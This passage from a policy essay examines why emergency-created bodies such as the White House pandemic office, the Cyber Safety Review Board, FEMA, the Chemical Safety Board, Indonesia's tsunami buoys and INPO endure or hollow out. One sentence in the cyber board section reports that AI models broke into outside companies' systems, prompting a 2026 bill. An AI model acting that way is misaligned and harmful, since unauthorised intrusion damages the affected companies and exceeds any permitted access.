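In December 2022, Congress tried to make the next arrangement more permanent by passing the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). The office opened in the summer of 2023 and took over the work of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*. Its first director, retired major general Paul Friedrichs, for a time ran both OPPR and the restored NSC directorate, according to HSToday.

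OPPR coordinated the federal response to bird flu, partly through regular meetings between agencies, and wrote a playbook for handling outbreaks. It also mapped government-wide spending on vaccines, drugs and tests. Reports of its size vary. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, Time counted 18 just before Trump's second inauguration, and Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* gives about 20. Different ways of counting staff on loan from other agencies may explain the discrepancy.

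More than half of the office's 18 staff members were due to leave by inauguration day in January 2025, which is fairly normal for a White House office, where many people come and go with the president. But the six staff members the new administration inherited had also all left by the end of June, as a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health. The office then stood empty for about a year, although the law requiring it was still in force.

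Sources disagree even about who led OPPR in 2025. Reports in February named Gerald Parker, an experienced biosecurity official, as the new director. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025) recalled that the news had relieved infectious disease experts, and NOTUS also says Parker was appointed to head the office. The former OPPR leader says the appointment never happened and that Parker ran only the NSC's biosecurity directorate, with a small team, until he resigned in July. That account is more specific, though it comes from someone with an obvious stake in the office. In either case, both the office and the directorate were empty by August 2025.

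The White House restaffed both offices in early July 2026, with one person each, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to lead OPPR and brought Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, back to the NSC as director of bioresponse. A former White House official told NOTUS that OPPR could not function "as an army of one". Less than five months later, the health secretary announced that Brenner would become acting head of the Food and Drug Administration. ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) does not name a successor at OPPR or mention OPPR in its account of her career.

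The White House told NOTUS that three councils, including the NSC, were handling pandemic preparedness. Morrison defended the 2018 merger in much the same way, but this time there is a little evidence to check the claim against. In 2025 Trump signed an order that paused "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful to people, and gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for new rules. More than a year later the rules had not appeared. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible. This is only one policy and one anonymous explanation, but the president had asked for the rules, so a lack of interest at the top can't easily explain the delay.

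### The cyber board

In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose customers included several federal departments. Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was meant to study serious cyber incidents roughly as accident investigators study plane crashes. It had 20 members from government and industry, by MeriTalk's count, and most had other full-time jobs.

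The order directed the board to begin with the SolarWinds breach, but the board began with Log4Shell, a flaw in free software that a vast number of programs relied on, and never published a SolarWinds review. An executive order evidently doesn't always bind even the administration that issued it. Gizmodo lists the board's next two subjects as the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service, in which hackers linked to China read the mail of senior US officials. The Microsoft report, published in 2024, was unusually blunt for the work of a board that included company executives. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

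The board then began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into the networks of major US telephone companies. The investigation was still at an early stage in January 2025, when DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. In *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (Axios, 2025), one dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start from scratch, even with the old interview notes.

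The board lost its members in a day, though hollowing out is often gradual. Its performance seems to have had little to do with the decision, since DHS treated every committee the same way. In a letter, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) complained that the department had also emptied committees that Congress "created and required", including one that advised the Coast Guard on navigation in the Great Lakes. So committees established by statute lost their members along with a board established only by executive order.

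DHS deputy secretary Troy Edgar told senators in February that the department would bring the board back "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive, while a senior House Republican asked for a review of the board's work. In May four Democratic senators urged the department to act in a letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025).

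By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress were proposing a new body. In September, after AI models had broken into outside companies' systems, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, after a run of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). In both cases, members of Congress revived the idea only after new focusing events.

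### Would a statute have saved the cyber board?

DHS had itself asked Congress to put the board into law. Its proposal, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have required the homeland security secretary to keep such a board and assign it permanent staff. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing in January 2024, recorded in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), but Congress did not pass the proposal.

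The bill's text shows roughly what would have happened in January 2025 if it had become law. The secretary would have had to appoint at least one member from each of seven federal bodies, such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. The numbers of federal and outside members could never have differed by more than one, so the board would have needed at least six outside members and at least thirteen members in total.

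The secretary would still have chosen every member of the board. Outside members would have served two-year terms, but nothing in the text prevented the secretary from dismissing them early. In US law, whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss that official unless Congress provides otherwise. The secretary could therefore have stopped the Salt Typhoon inquiry on the same day. The department would then have had to appoint a new board of thirteen or more members, but with no deadline for doing so. Two-thirds of the members could have voted to open an investigation without waiting for the secretary or the president, but this power would have been unusable while the board was empty.

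The bill would have made a bigger difference to the board's powers. The existing board relied on companies to cooperate. The bill would have let it issue subpoenas, which an executive order cannot authorise by itself, and companies that volunteered information would have had some protection against its use in lawsuits. Founders who want an investigator with subpoena power therefore need a statute, whether or not it helps the body last.

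### What OPPR's statute did

The two White House health units come close to a controlled comparison. They worked on the same subject under the same president, and for a while under the same head, but only OPPR was backed by an act of Congress. Both were empty by the end of July 2025, and both got a single official in July 2026. Their staffing shows no sign that the statute gave OPPR extra protection.

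The law did keep the office in existence, so the White House could put Brenner in charge without asking Congress. But this advantage is limited, because the NSC post needed no new law either, and Biden had restored the whole directorate within days of taking office. Presidents can create a small pandemic unit without a statute if they want one, or leave the statutory office empty if they don't. The law probably matters most when a president is indifferent, because a legal duty gives staff, senators and campaigners something definite to complain about.

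Criticism seems to have done the White House little harm in this case. Critics wrote articles, and in July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sent Freedom of Information Act requests to OPPR and the health department, asking what plans the office was using and what meetings it had called. OPPR's basis in statute may have helped a little here. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the NSC, so moving preparedness work there makes it harder for the public to see.

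These cases are weak evidence about statutes in general. OPPR was in the White House, where a president has the most control, and it depended on people who were likely to leave with the president who hired them. The Transportation Security Administration also rests on a statute, but it has tens of thousands of permanent employees, and no administration could empty it by declining to fill a few posts. All three bodies that lost their people were less than four years old at the time, and each time the president was from a different party than the president in office when the body was created. Age and the change of party might have been enough to cause the losses, whatever the legal basis.

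Still, OPPR shows a problem with the statistics on survival. A study that counts legal endings would record the office as surviving during the year it had no staff. If presidents tend to abolish bodies created by executive action but merely empty those created by statute, statutes will look more protective than they are. Suppose that 4% of bodies in each group stop working every year. The executive ones all close formally, while half of the statutory ones close and half stay open with no staff. The records would show a yearly hazard rate of 4% for executive bodies and 2% for statutory ones. That is the twofold advantage Lewis found, even though work stopped equally often in both groups. Nobody knows how common empty statutory offices were between 1946 and 1997, so this may explain very little of Lewis's result, but it is a reason not to treat the result as a measure of whether the work continued.

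### What else the law has to settle

A president who doesn't want an office that the law requires can still weaken it through appointments. Markey's bill would create a board of five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. Boards with that combination lasted much longer in Lewis's data. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, which would make it harder to pack the board with loyalists but would let a president keep it from starting by nominating nobody. Even with a law in place, the Chemical Safety Board's start was delayed by more than seven years. Congress could reduce the risk by naming a career official to run a body whenever its top post is vacant.

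Dismissals are harder to prevent. Congress can limit the grounds on which a president may remove a body's members, but the Supreme Court has narrowed that power since 2020. Fixed terms alone don't stop a president who is willing to fire members and defend the dismissals in court.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which grew out of the response to the attacks of September 2001, is an independent agency with a statute and limits on party membership. According to Brookings, Trump fired its Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member and no quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for the board to act. The agency still existed and the remaining member kept their job, but the board could not issue a report. The staff or the remaining member could still publish findings in their own name on one surveillance project, which the board had opened while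 it had a quorum.

That exception suggests that any investigation board's staff should be allowed to finish and publish inquiries the board has already opened. The Salt Typhoon review might have survived under such a rule, if the staff had also kept their jobs. Congress can also let members stay on until their successors arrive, though that doesn't help if the president has fired them. Lowering the quorum is riskier, because a board that one person can run is hard to paralyse, but few people will trust its findings on a politically awkward case.

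A body created by law still needs Congress to fund it. A 2026 bill would establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on testing AI models. The bill's founding clause begins "Subject to the availability of appropriations", in the text published by Bill Sponsor. Such phrases are routine, and they mean that the duty to run the body lapses in practice if Congress provides no money. The DHS proposal for the cyber board had no funding clause. A separate budget line makes a cut visible and gives the body's supporters a specific sum to defend. It doesn't force anyone to hire staff, although a 1974 law restricts a president's freedom to withhold money that Congress has approved.

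Reporting duties are a less demanding option. If a law requires a yearly report to Congress that includes the number of staff, the posts left vacant and the date of the last exercise, the public can see when an empty office misses its deadline. Three deadlines for the missing gain-of-function rules passed without any obvious penalty, which suggests that deadlines alone may not achieve much. A missed report would matter more if Congress made something the White House wanted, such as part of its own office budget, conditional on the report.

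### How to find out

A proper test would follow many small emergency-built bodies, some created by law and others by executive order. It would record each year whether each body still legally existed, how many people worked there, whether the top post was filled and what the body produced. The comparison would have to cover several changes of president and separate White House offices from bodies inside departments with their own career staff.

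A smaller test is already available from January 2025, when DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in a single decision. Statutes required some of those committees but not others, so a researcher could record when each one got new members and when it next met. The comparison would have to account for other differences between the committees. One that advises on Great Lakes shipping has an industry to lobby for its return, while the Cyber Safety Review Board had just embarrassed one of the largest companies in its field. If the required committees came back much sooner than similar ones without a statute, that would be good evidence that a law helps a body recover after its members are dismissed, even when it can't prevent the dismissals.

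## Can a body survive and lose the ability to do its job?

A body can survive and lose the ability to do its job, and the White House pandemic office that stood empty for a year is an extreme case. More often, a body keeps most of its staff but gets worse at its work, and a list of which bodies legally ended doesn't show that decline. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has existed continuously since 1979, but official reviewers have found it badly prepared, then much improved, then badly prepared again.

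### FEMA up to Hurricane Katrina

President Jimmy Carter created FEMA by merging government offices for disasters, fire, insurance and civil defence, after state governors complained about dealing with so many. So it was not a response to a single emergency, though it opened a few days after the Three Mile Island accident. Later crises have reshaped it several times.

In the 1980s FEMA spent much of its money and effort on plans for nuclear war. It responded slowly to Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. In a 1993 review, the National Academy of Public Administration blamed weak political appointees, scattered legal authority and the continuing emphasis on civil defence. FEMA belonged to no department at the time, so other priorities can evidently crowd out disaster work in an independent agency too.

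Bill Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run emergency management in Arkansas. Witt moved staff from civil defence to natural disasters and began sending people and supplies before states had formally asked for them. Talk of abolishing the agency died down after the Midwest floods of 1993 and the Northridge earthquake of 1994, though no disaster in those years flooded a large city. Witt made these changes with mostly the same staff, which is a fair argument for keeping an agency's legal structure and workforce even when it performs badly.

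In March 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose main purpose was to prevent terrorism. FEMA's head no longer reported directly to the president, and DHS gave control of preparedness grants to another office. In July 2004 FEMA ran Hurricane Pam, an exercise that simulated a storm flooding New Orleans. A shortage of money delayed the follow-up workshops, and the response plan was unfinished when Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. A Senate investigation found that 15% to 20% of FEMA's permanent posts had been vacant.

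The merger into DHS does not by itself explain FEMA's poor response to Katrina, although Michael Brown, who led the agency at the time, blamed it. The Coast Guard moved into DHS on the same day as FEMA and rescued more than 33,000 people after the storm. It had kept its own helicopters, boats and chain of command. The law that created DHS also barred the department from significantly reducing the Coast Guard's capabilities, but gave FEMA no such protection. State and city governments also failed, and the levees broke. A well-run FEMA could have brought help sooner but could not have prevented the flood.

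The Senate investigators wanted to abolish FEMA and replace it with a stronger body under a new name, still inside DHS. Congress instead kept FEMA and strengthened it through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The two plans had much the same aim, but many survival studies would have recorded the first as the end of an agency and the second as its survival.

*FEMA Workforce* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes the main protections in the 2006 law. FEMA's administrator must know emergency management and have at least five years of executive experience. The homeland security secretary may not "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's functions or its capability to perform them. Unlike most founding rules, which protect an agency's existence, this one tries to protect FEMA's ability to do its job.

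FEMA was still not fully ready. After the 2017 hurricanes, one Puerto Rican municipality's contact at FEMA changed at least six times. At the start of fiscal year 2022, the agency had about 35% fewer staff than it needed. When Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck within two weeks of each other in autumn 2024, FEMA deployed a record 13,500 employees, some of them not fully trained. By that November, only 4% of its main field workforce was available to deploy elsewhere.

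FEMA was short of staff but recovering when it was cut in 2025. It sorts its field workforce into groups by type of work, and the number of groups with less than 70% of their target staff fell from 13 of 23 in October 2023 to nine in November 2024.

### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

Days into his second term, Donald Trump threatened to get rid of FEMA. The table shows what happened to its workforce, using GAO's figures.

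| Period | Departures | Departures as a share of average staff | New hires | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 2,767 | 12% | 3,952 | 22,855 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 2,791 | 12% | 4,275 | 23,863 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 4,321 | 17% | 2,907 | 25,134 |
| October 2025 to mid-May 2026 | 2,545 | 12% | 134 | 21,742 |

FEMA's average staffing was highest in fiscal year 2025, the same year that departures jumped by 55%. The fiscal year began in October 2024, so the average includes the months before the cuts. Anyone who judged the agency by its average staffing would have missed the problem for about a year. Under a hiring freeze, FEMA then hired only 134 people in seven and a half months, while people kept leaving at an annual rate of about 19% of the workforce.

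By April 2026 FEMA had about 21,000 employees, only 8% below its 2023 average, but it had lost much more of its experience. It normally has 95 to 100 senior executives and had been losing about 13 a year. Between 20 January 2025 and 10 January 2026 it lost 58. Some regional offices told GAO that many of their leaders were filling posts temporarily and new to the work.

FEMA also gave up some of its ways of knowing whether it was ready. It withdrew its strategic plan in May 2025 and had not issued another by July 2026. It suspended its staffing targets and changed its data collection so much that GAO could not compare staffing gaps in 2025 and 2026 with earlier ones. Officials told GAO they were "wandering around in the dark" while they waited for guidance from a review council that Trump had appointed, which missed three deadlines.

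DHS also tightened its control over money. From June 2025 to April 2026, the secretary had to approve every contract, grant or award above $100,000, and some FEMA officials said this delayed their grants. FEMA also tried to end a programme that paid for protection against future disasters, but a judge ruled the attempt unlawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*.

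The clearest test of the 2006 law was a plan to halve FEMA's workforce. FEMA's own offices had recommended keeping about 23,000 people, but the plan the agency sent to DHS in December 2025 allowed for 11,383. In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled that DHS had broken the law by directing the cut, and wrote that the number seemed to have come "from thin air" (ABC News, *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts*, 2026).

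The ruling shows that a law can give a court some standard for judging whether a department is damaging an agency, but not that the law saved FEMA's staff. The agency never carried out the 50% cut, and new leaders at FEMA and DHS had already begun rehiring people when Illston ruled. By then, thousands had left through resignations, retirements and expired contracts, which are harder to challenge than a single plan with a numerical target.

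### Is a smaller FEMA a hollow one?

David Richardson, who led FEMA for part of 2025, thinks most of its headquarters staff are unnecessary. In *Last Chance* (2026), he puts headquarters at about 6,000 people and argues that 1,000 could carry out the tasks the law requires. In his view, states have come to rely on federal money for disasters they could handle themselves, and a large FEMA encourages this reliance.

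The administration has moved partway towards this position. *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026) reports that Richardson, who tried to eliminate the agency, now says the government has abandoned that goal. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as administrator. He had led FEMA temporarily in 2025 and lost the job after publicly opposing its elimination, according to *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA* (Aoun Angueira, 2026). But in October FEMA's head told states to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help, according to *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (Political Wire, 2026).

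If Congress made states responsible for most disasters, a smaller FEMA might be able to handle the rest. The Congressional Research Service notes that bills in Congress and the review council's proposals both point towards a larger state role. Until the law changes, FEMA has the same duties and fewer people to carry them out, as GAO observed in September 2025. States would also need time to build up their own staff and reserves. Cutting federal capacity before changing the law leaves a gap in disaster response during which hurricanes can still strike.

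There is little direct evidence of how FEMA now performs. Its spokesperson told Inside Climate News that it was ready for the 2026 hurricane season. *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut* (Heckman, 2026) reports that DHS secretary Markwayne Mullin has pointed to new technology as a way to manage with fewer people. Chris Currie, who directed the GAO audit, said in GAO's *At FEMA, Staff Reductions And Lack of Planning May Impact Readiness* (2026) that the cuts had left the agency weaker. GAO's strongest finding is that nobody checked beforehand whether FEMA could do its work with fewer people. That is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show how FEMA would handle another disaster like Katrina.

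One smaller failure did reach the public. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, survivors who called FEMA faced long waits and unanswered calls. Earlier that year, when call numbers returned to normal, the agency had cut its extra call-centre support by about half, which would have seemed a sensible saving in any month without a flood.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board has fewer than a hundred employees, so even a small loss can stop its work. The 1990 law that created it followed Bhopal and a 1989 explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 people. The board opened late because the Clinton administration at first left chemical accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which already regulated the industry. The board had no money to start until the 1998 budget.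 A study that measures the board's lifespan from the 1990 law would include those idle years.

By law the board has five members, but for well over a year from spring 2020 it had only one. That member could still make decisions alone, because the board's rules didn't require more than one member to be present, but investigations piled up and the backlog had reached 17 by 2022. With two and then three members, and more investigators, the board cleared the backlog by the end of 2023.

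A late report can cost lives if another plant has the same fault and its managers don't know. The board published the last volumes of its report on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2016, six years after the accident, and by then the industry and its regulators had already made many of their own changes. (That delay had several causes, including a court fight over evidence.)

Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board. Congress kept funding it, but even failed proposals to close an agency can weaken it. In 2018 the EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the board, warned that uncertainty about its future made it harder to hire and keep staff.

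The threat to close the board returned in Trump's second term. The administration had already moved to eliminate it when a chemical tank failed in Longview, Washington, in May 2026, killing 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). In June, the board was still investigating chemical disasters in West Virginia while the administration sought to close it, according to the headline of Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

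### Indonesia's tsunami buoys

Equipment can decay even when nobody proposes to close the body responsible for it. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed roughly 170,000 people in Indonesia alone, foreign governments helped Indonesia build a warning system that included 22 buoys. Each buoy relayed signals from a seabed sensor that could detect a passing tsunami by the change in water pressure.

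After the 2018 tsunami in Sulawesi, Indonesia's disaster agency said that none of the country's 22 tsunami detection buoys had worked since 2012. Vandals had damaged some, and there was too little money for repairs. The national warning centre stayed open throughout. It relied on earthquake readings, computer models and coastal tide gauges, so it could determine that a tsunami was likely but had little data on the wave at sea.

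On 28 September 2018 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck near the city of Palu. The earthquake, the tsunami and collapsing ground killed more than 4,000 people, and many news reports connected the deaths with the broken buoys. For Palu itself that connection is weak. A tsunami in deep water travels at about

$$v = \sqrt{gd}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $d$ is the depth of the water. At 2,000 metres this comes to about 140 metres a second, or 500 kilometres an hour. A wave would take about 12 minutes to reach a buoy 100 kilometres away, and 6 minutes to reach one 50 kilometres away. The first waves hit parts of Palu's bay within a few minutes of the earthquake. Officials would still have had to read the signal and pass on a warning, by which time most people on the beach would have had no chance to use it.

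The warning centre issued an alert about five minutes after the earthquake, without any buoys. But the earthquake had cut power and phone lines, and many people near the shore heard no warning. A buoy also could not have helped residents of the neighbourhoods where the soil turned to liquid and swallowed houses.

Working buoys could have helped elsewhere. They are most useful on coasts that a wave takes half an hour or more to reach, and they can also let officials cancel a false alarm with some confidence. In December 2018 part of the Anak Krakatau volcano slid into the sea and caused a tsunami that killed more than 400 people. No large earthquake had occurred to set off the warning system, and the wave took roughly half an hour to reach the worst-hit coasts. A working sensor in the Sunda Strait might have saved some of those people.

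To replace the buoys, Indonesia had been developing a network of seabed sensors connected to the shore by cable. American funders had spent about $3 million on a prototype off Sumatra. According to press reports after the Palu disaster, the project had stalled while Indonesian agencies argued over the roughly $69,000 needed to finish it.

### How the ability goes

The damage is easier to repair in some of these cases than in others. A president and Senate who want a working Chemical Safety Board can fill its seats in months. FEMA can hire 58 new senior executives, but it can't quickly hire people who remember what went wrong in Puerto Rico. Its officials told GAO in 2025 that losing staff could also reduce its capacity to train the rest, Douglas reported for Reuters. One year's losses may therefore still do harm several years later.

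Maintenance is easy to postpone because skipping it has no visible effect at first. A donor can open a new warning system at a ceremony, but the ships that service its buoys need money every year. The system can decline without anyone deciding that it should, as the US preparedness grants did when inflation reduced their value.

Repairing one part may also achieve less than people expect. Suppose a tsunami warning works only if a sensor detects the wave, officials issue an alert, sirens sound, and people run. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the time. Better sensors that work 99% of the time raise this to only 72%. If the sirens work 20% of the time, the chain works at most about 16% of the time, however good the sensors are. Palu had a weakness of this kind, since an alert was issued but didn't reach the beach.

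A realistic exercise would probably have exposed that weakness, but it would have had to cut the power and check who still got the message. Practice can matter more than equipment when a tsunami is minutes away. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, families had passed down stories of a 1907 tsunami that taught people to run for the hills after a strong earthquake. The 2004 tsunami destroyed villages there, but only seven of about 78,000 islanders died.

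Hurricane Pam shows that holding an exercise isn't enough either. FEMA had found the problem but didn't pay for the rest of the work. An unfinished plan can be worse than no plan if officials elsewhere think somebody has dealt with the risk.

### The case for merging

There are good reasons to merge disaster bodies into larger departments, even though FEMA's experience inside DHS may suggest keeping them separate. A large department has more buying power than a small body, has lawyers and computer systems that a small body could not afford, and can lend staff in an emergency. In 2024, almost 1,300 volunteers from other federal agencies helped FEMA respond to Helene and Milton. FEMA itself exists because governors preferred one large agency to many small ones.

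A merger can also make a small body less vulnerable to elimination. The Chemical Safety Board has its own line in the budget, so a president can easily propose to delete it. A unit inside the EPA would be harder to single out, and New Deal offices inside departments were safer than independent ones in their early years. But an investigator has a particular reason to stay separate. The Chemical Safety Board sometimes has to say that the EPA's own rules or inspections failed, and it could hardly do that freely if it were part of the EPA.

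Shared resources are least reliable when the whole government is shrinking. FEMA expected to borrow about 600 people in 2025 but only about 240 in 2026, because the agencies that lend them had lost staff too. A department's budget troubles also affect all its parts. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) counted 118 days of DHS shutdowns, during which it lost access to FEMA's online training and stopped receiving reimbursements. An independent FEMA would still have been affected by any government-wide shutdown, but not by one limited to DHS.

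The Coast Guard's record in Hurricane Katrina suggests that a merger can work if the smaller body keeps its own equipment, people and authority to act. FEMA got a similar guarantee only in 2006, after it had failed. It would be better to write such a guarantee into the merger itself, along with a list of the posts and exercises that the department must keep funding.

### Signs that can be checked

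An outsider could look, before a disaster happens, for signs that a body is losing the ability to do its job. The table lists seven proposed signs and something to compare each one against, because a single figure means little by itself.

| Sign | Compare it with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of key posts filled | A target from before any cuts | The body can lower or drop the target |
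| Senior departures in a year | The average of earlier years | Some people leave after every election |
| Months with an acting head or empty seats | The number of posts the law provides for | One capable person can keep some work going |
| Equipment sending usable data today | Equipment installed | A working sensor may be too far away to help |
| Faults fixed since the last full exercise | Faults the exercise found | Managers can make exercises too easy |
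| Age of the oldest open investigation | The body's usual time to finish | A board can clear old cases by doing them badly |
| What the body publishes | What it published a year earlier | Some changes are only to format |

The last sign is already visible at FEMA. In *Trump's FEMA Is Hiding Who It Leaves in the Lurch*, Stancil (2026) complains that the agency has cut back what it makes public about states' requests for disaster aid. Stancil writes for an advocacy group that opposes the administration, but readers can check the claim. The missing information matters because the president decides which requests to approve, and even a fully staffed FEMA can do little for a state whose request he has refused. A Politico analysis from March 2026, cited by Stateline, found that Trump had approved 89% of requests from Republican-led states and 23% of those from Democratic-led ones.

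Only 17% of FEMA's field workforce was available at the start of the 2024 hurricane season, and 15% at the start of the 2025 season. Most of the others were already working on earlier disasters, so the low figures partly reflect a heavy workload. The 2024 figure also came before the 2025 cuts. Senior departures are better evidence that FEMA lost capacity in 2025, because they rose to more than four times their usual level, which a busy season doesn't explain.

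GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring FEMA to report on its workforce planning before each hurricane season, when there would still be some time to move or borrow staff. Congress would need to set the staffing targets in advance, or have GAO set them, because FEMA has already suspended targets it set for itself.

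## Does it matter who pays and who uses the body between disasters?

The Chemical Safety Board and Indonesia's tsunami buoys both depended on money that a government could easily cut or delay, and on an ordinary day hardly anyone would have noticed if they had stopped working. Four institutions that each avoided at least one of these weaknesses have lasted more than 35 years. They began after a nuclear accident, a tanker spill, a wave of bank failures and a computer worm.

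The four bodies may have lasted because of money from outside the yearly government budget, regular work that keeps their staff in practice, or users who would complain if the service stopped. Most of them have all three, so we can't tell from their survival alone which one matters.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened two months later. Utilities had a selfish reason to pay for it, because another accident could turn the public against every reactor, including the well-run ones. They also hoped to escape stricter federal regulation, according to a 2011 review of nuclear safety by the consultancy StoneTurn, which drew on Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other*.

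Each utility pays INPO according to how many reactors it owns. A board made up mostly of utility chief executives approves the budget, which was $99 million in 2010. INPO can therefore match industry salaries, which government inspectorates often can't. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its inspections in 2011. A team of about 20 people spent five or six weeks on each one. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, then wrote up their findings and reviewed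 them with INPO's president. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, whether or not there had been an accident. It therefore did 33 inspections a year, with three or four under way in an average week.

INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. One executive told Claims Journal (2010) that executives return calls from INPO's CEO immediately.

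INPO earned some of this respect at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where its inspectors had found serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut, and an INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the plants against damage and lost power, can look at INPO's grades and charges more for a badly rated plant. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but a utility that left would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. By 2011 none had left.

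US plants became safer. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement, because every plant also had a federal regulator. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade body, lists several causes, including the regulator and the utilities' own safety culture. There is no group of US plants outside INPO to compare, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

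In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. A review described in NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* blamed the regulator, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up on relevant operating experience. Spreading that kind of experience is one of INPO's main jobs, so steady funding and constant practice evidently don't guarantee that a body will catch a rare problem.

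### INPO's secret reports

Critics of INPO most often object that the public can't see its findings. Federal inspectors may read its plant reports but not take copies. INPO officials told GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid and their employers defensive. A company worried about its reputation might aim only to meet the legal rules, though INPO wants it to exceed them. This is plausible, since the system depends on people admitting mistakes to employees of other companies.

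*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991) partly measured how much safety information the secrecy kept from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so roughly 6% of such warnings never reached the public. One of the dropped notices concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. Utilities still had to report individual events publicly, but people living near a plant could not learn that the regulator thought other plants might have the same fault.

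In 1985 a panel of industry leaders suggested a compromise in which INPO would name the best plants and those that needed special attention, but keep the rest of its findings private. According to StoneTurn, this was the only one of the panel's recommendations that the industry rejected. INPO's argument about candour is weaker against this proposal, because a list of names would not reveal what anyone had told an inspector.

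### A pipeline company that pays its critic

The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989. People whose fishing grounds and towns the spill had damaged wanted a permanent say in how the oil industry operated there. They formed what became the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC), whose members represent local communities and Alaska Native, fishing, tourism and environmental organisations.

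The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez, pays for the council. According to PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the agreement they signed in February 1990 requires Alyeska to provide yearly funding and give the council access to its facilities, but bars it from having "any degree of control" over how the council operates. The two sides renegotiate the funding every three years. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline, according to PWSRCAC's *About the Council*, which is sensible because it ties the end date to the hazard rather than to a fixed number of years.

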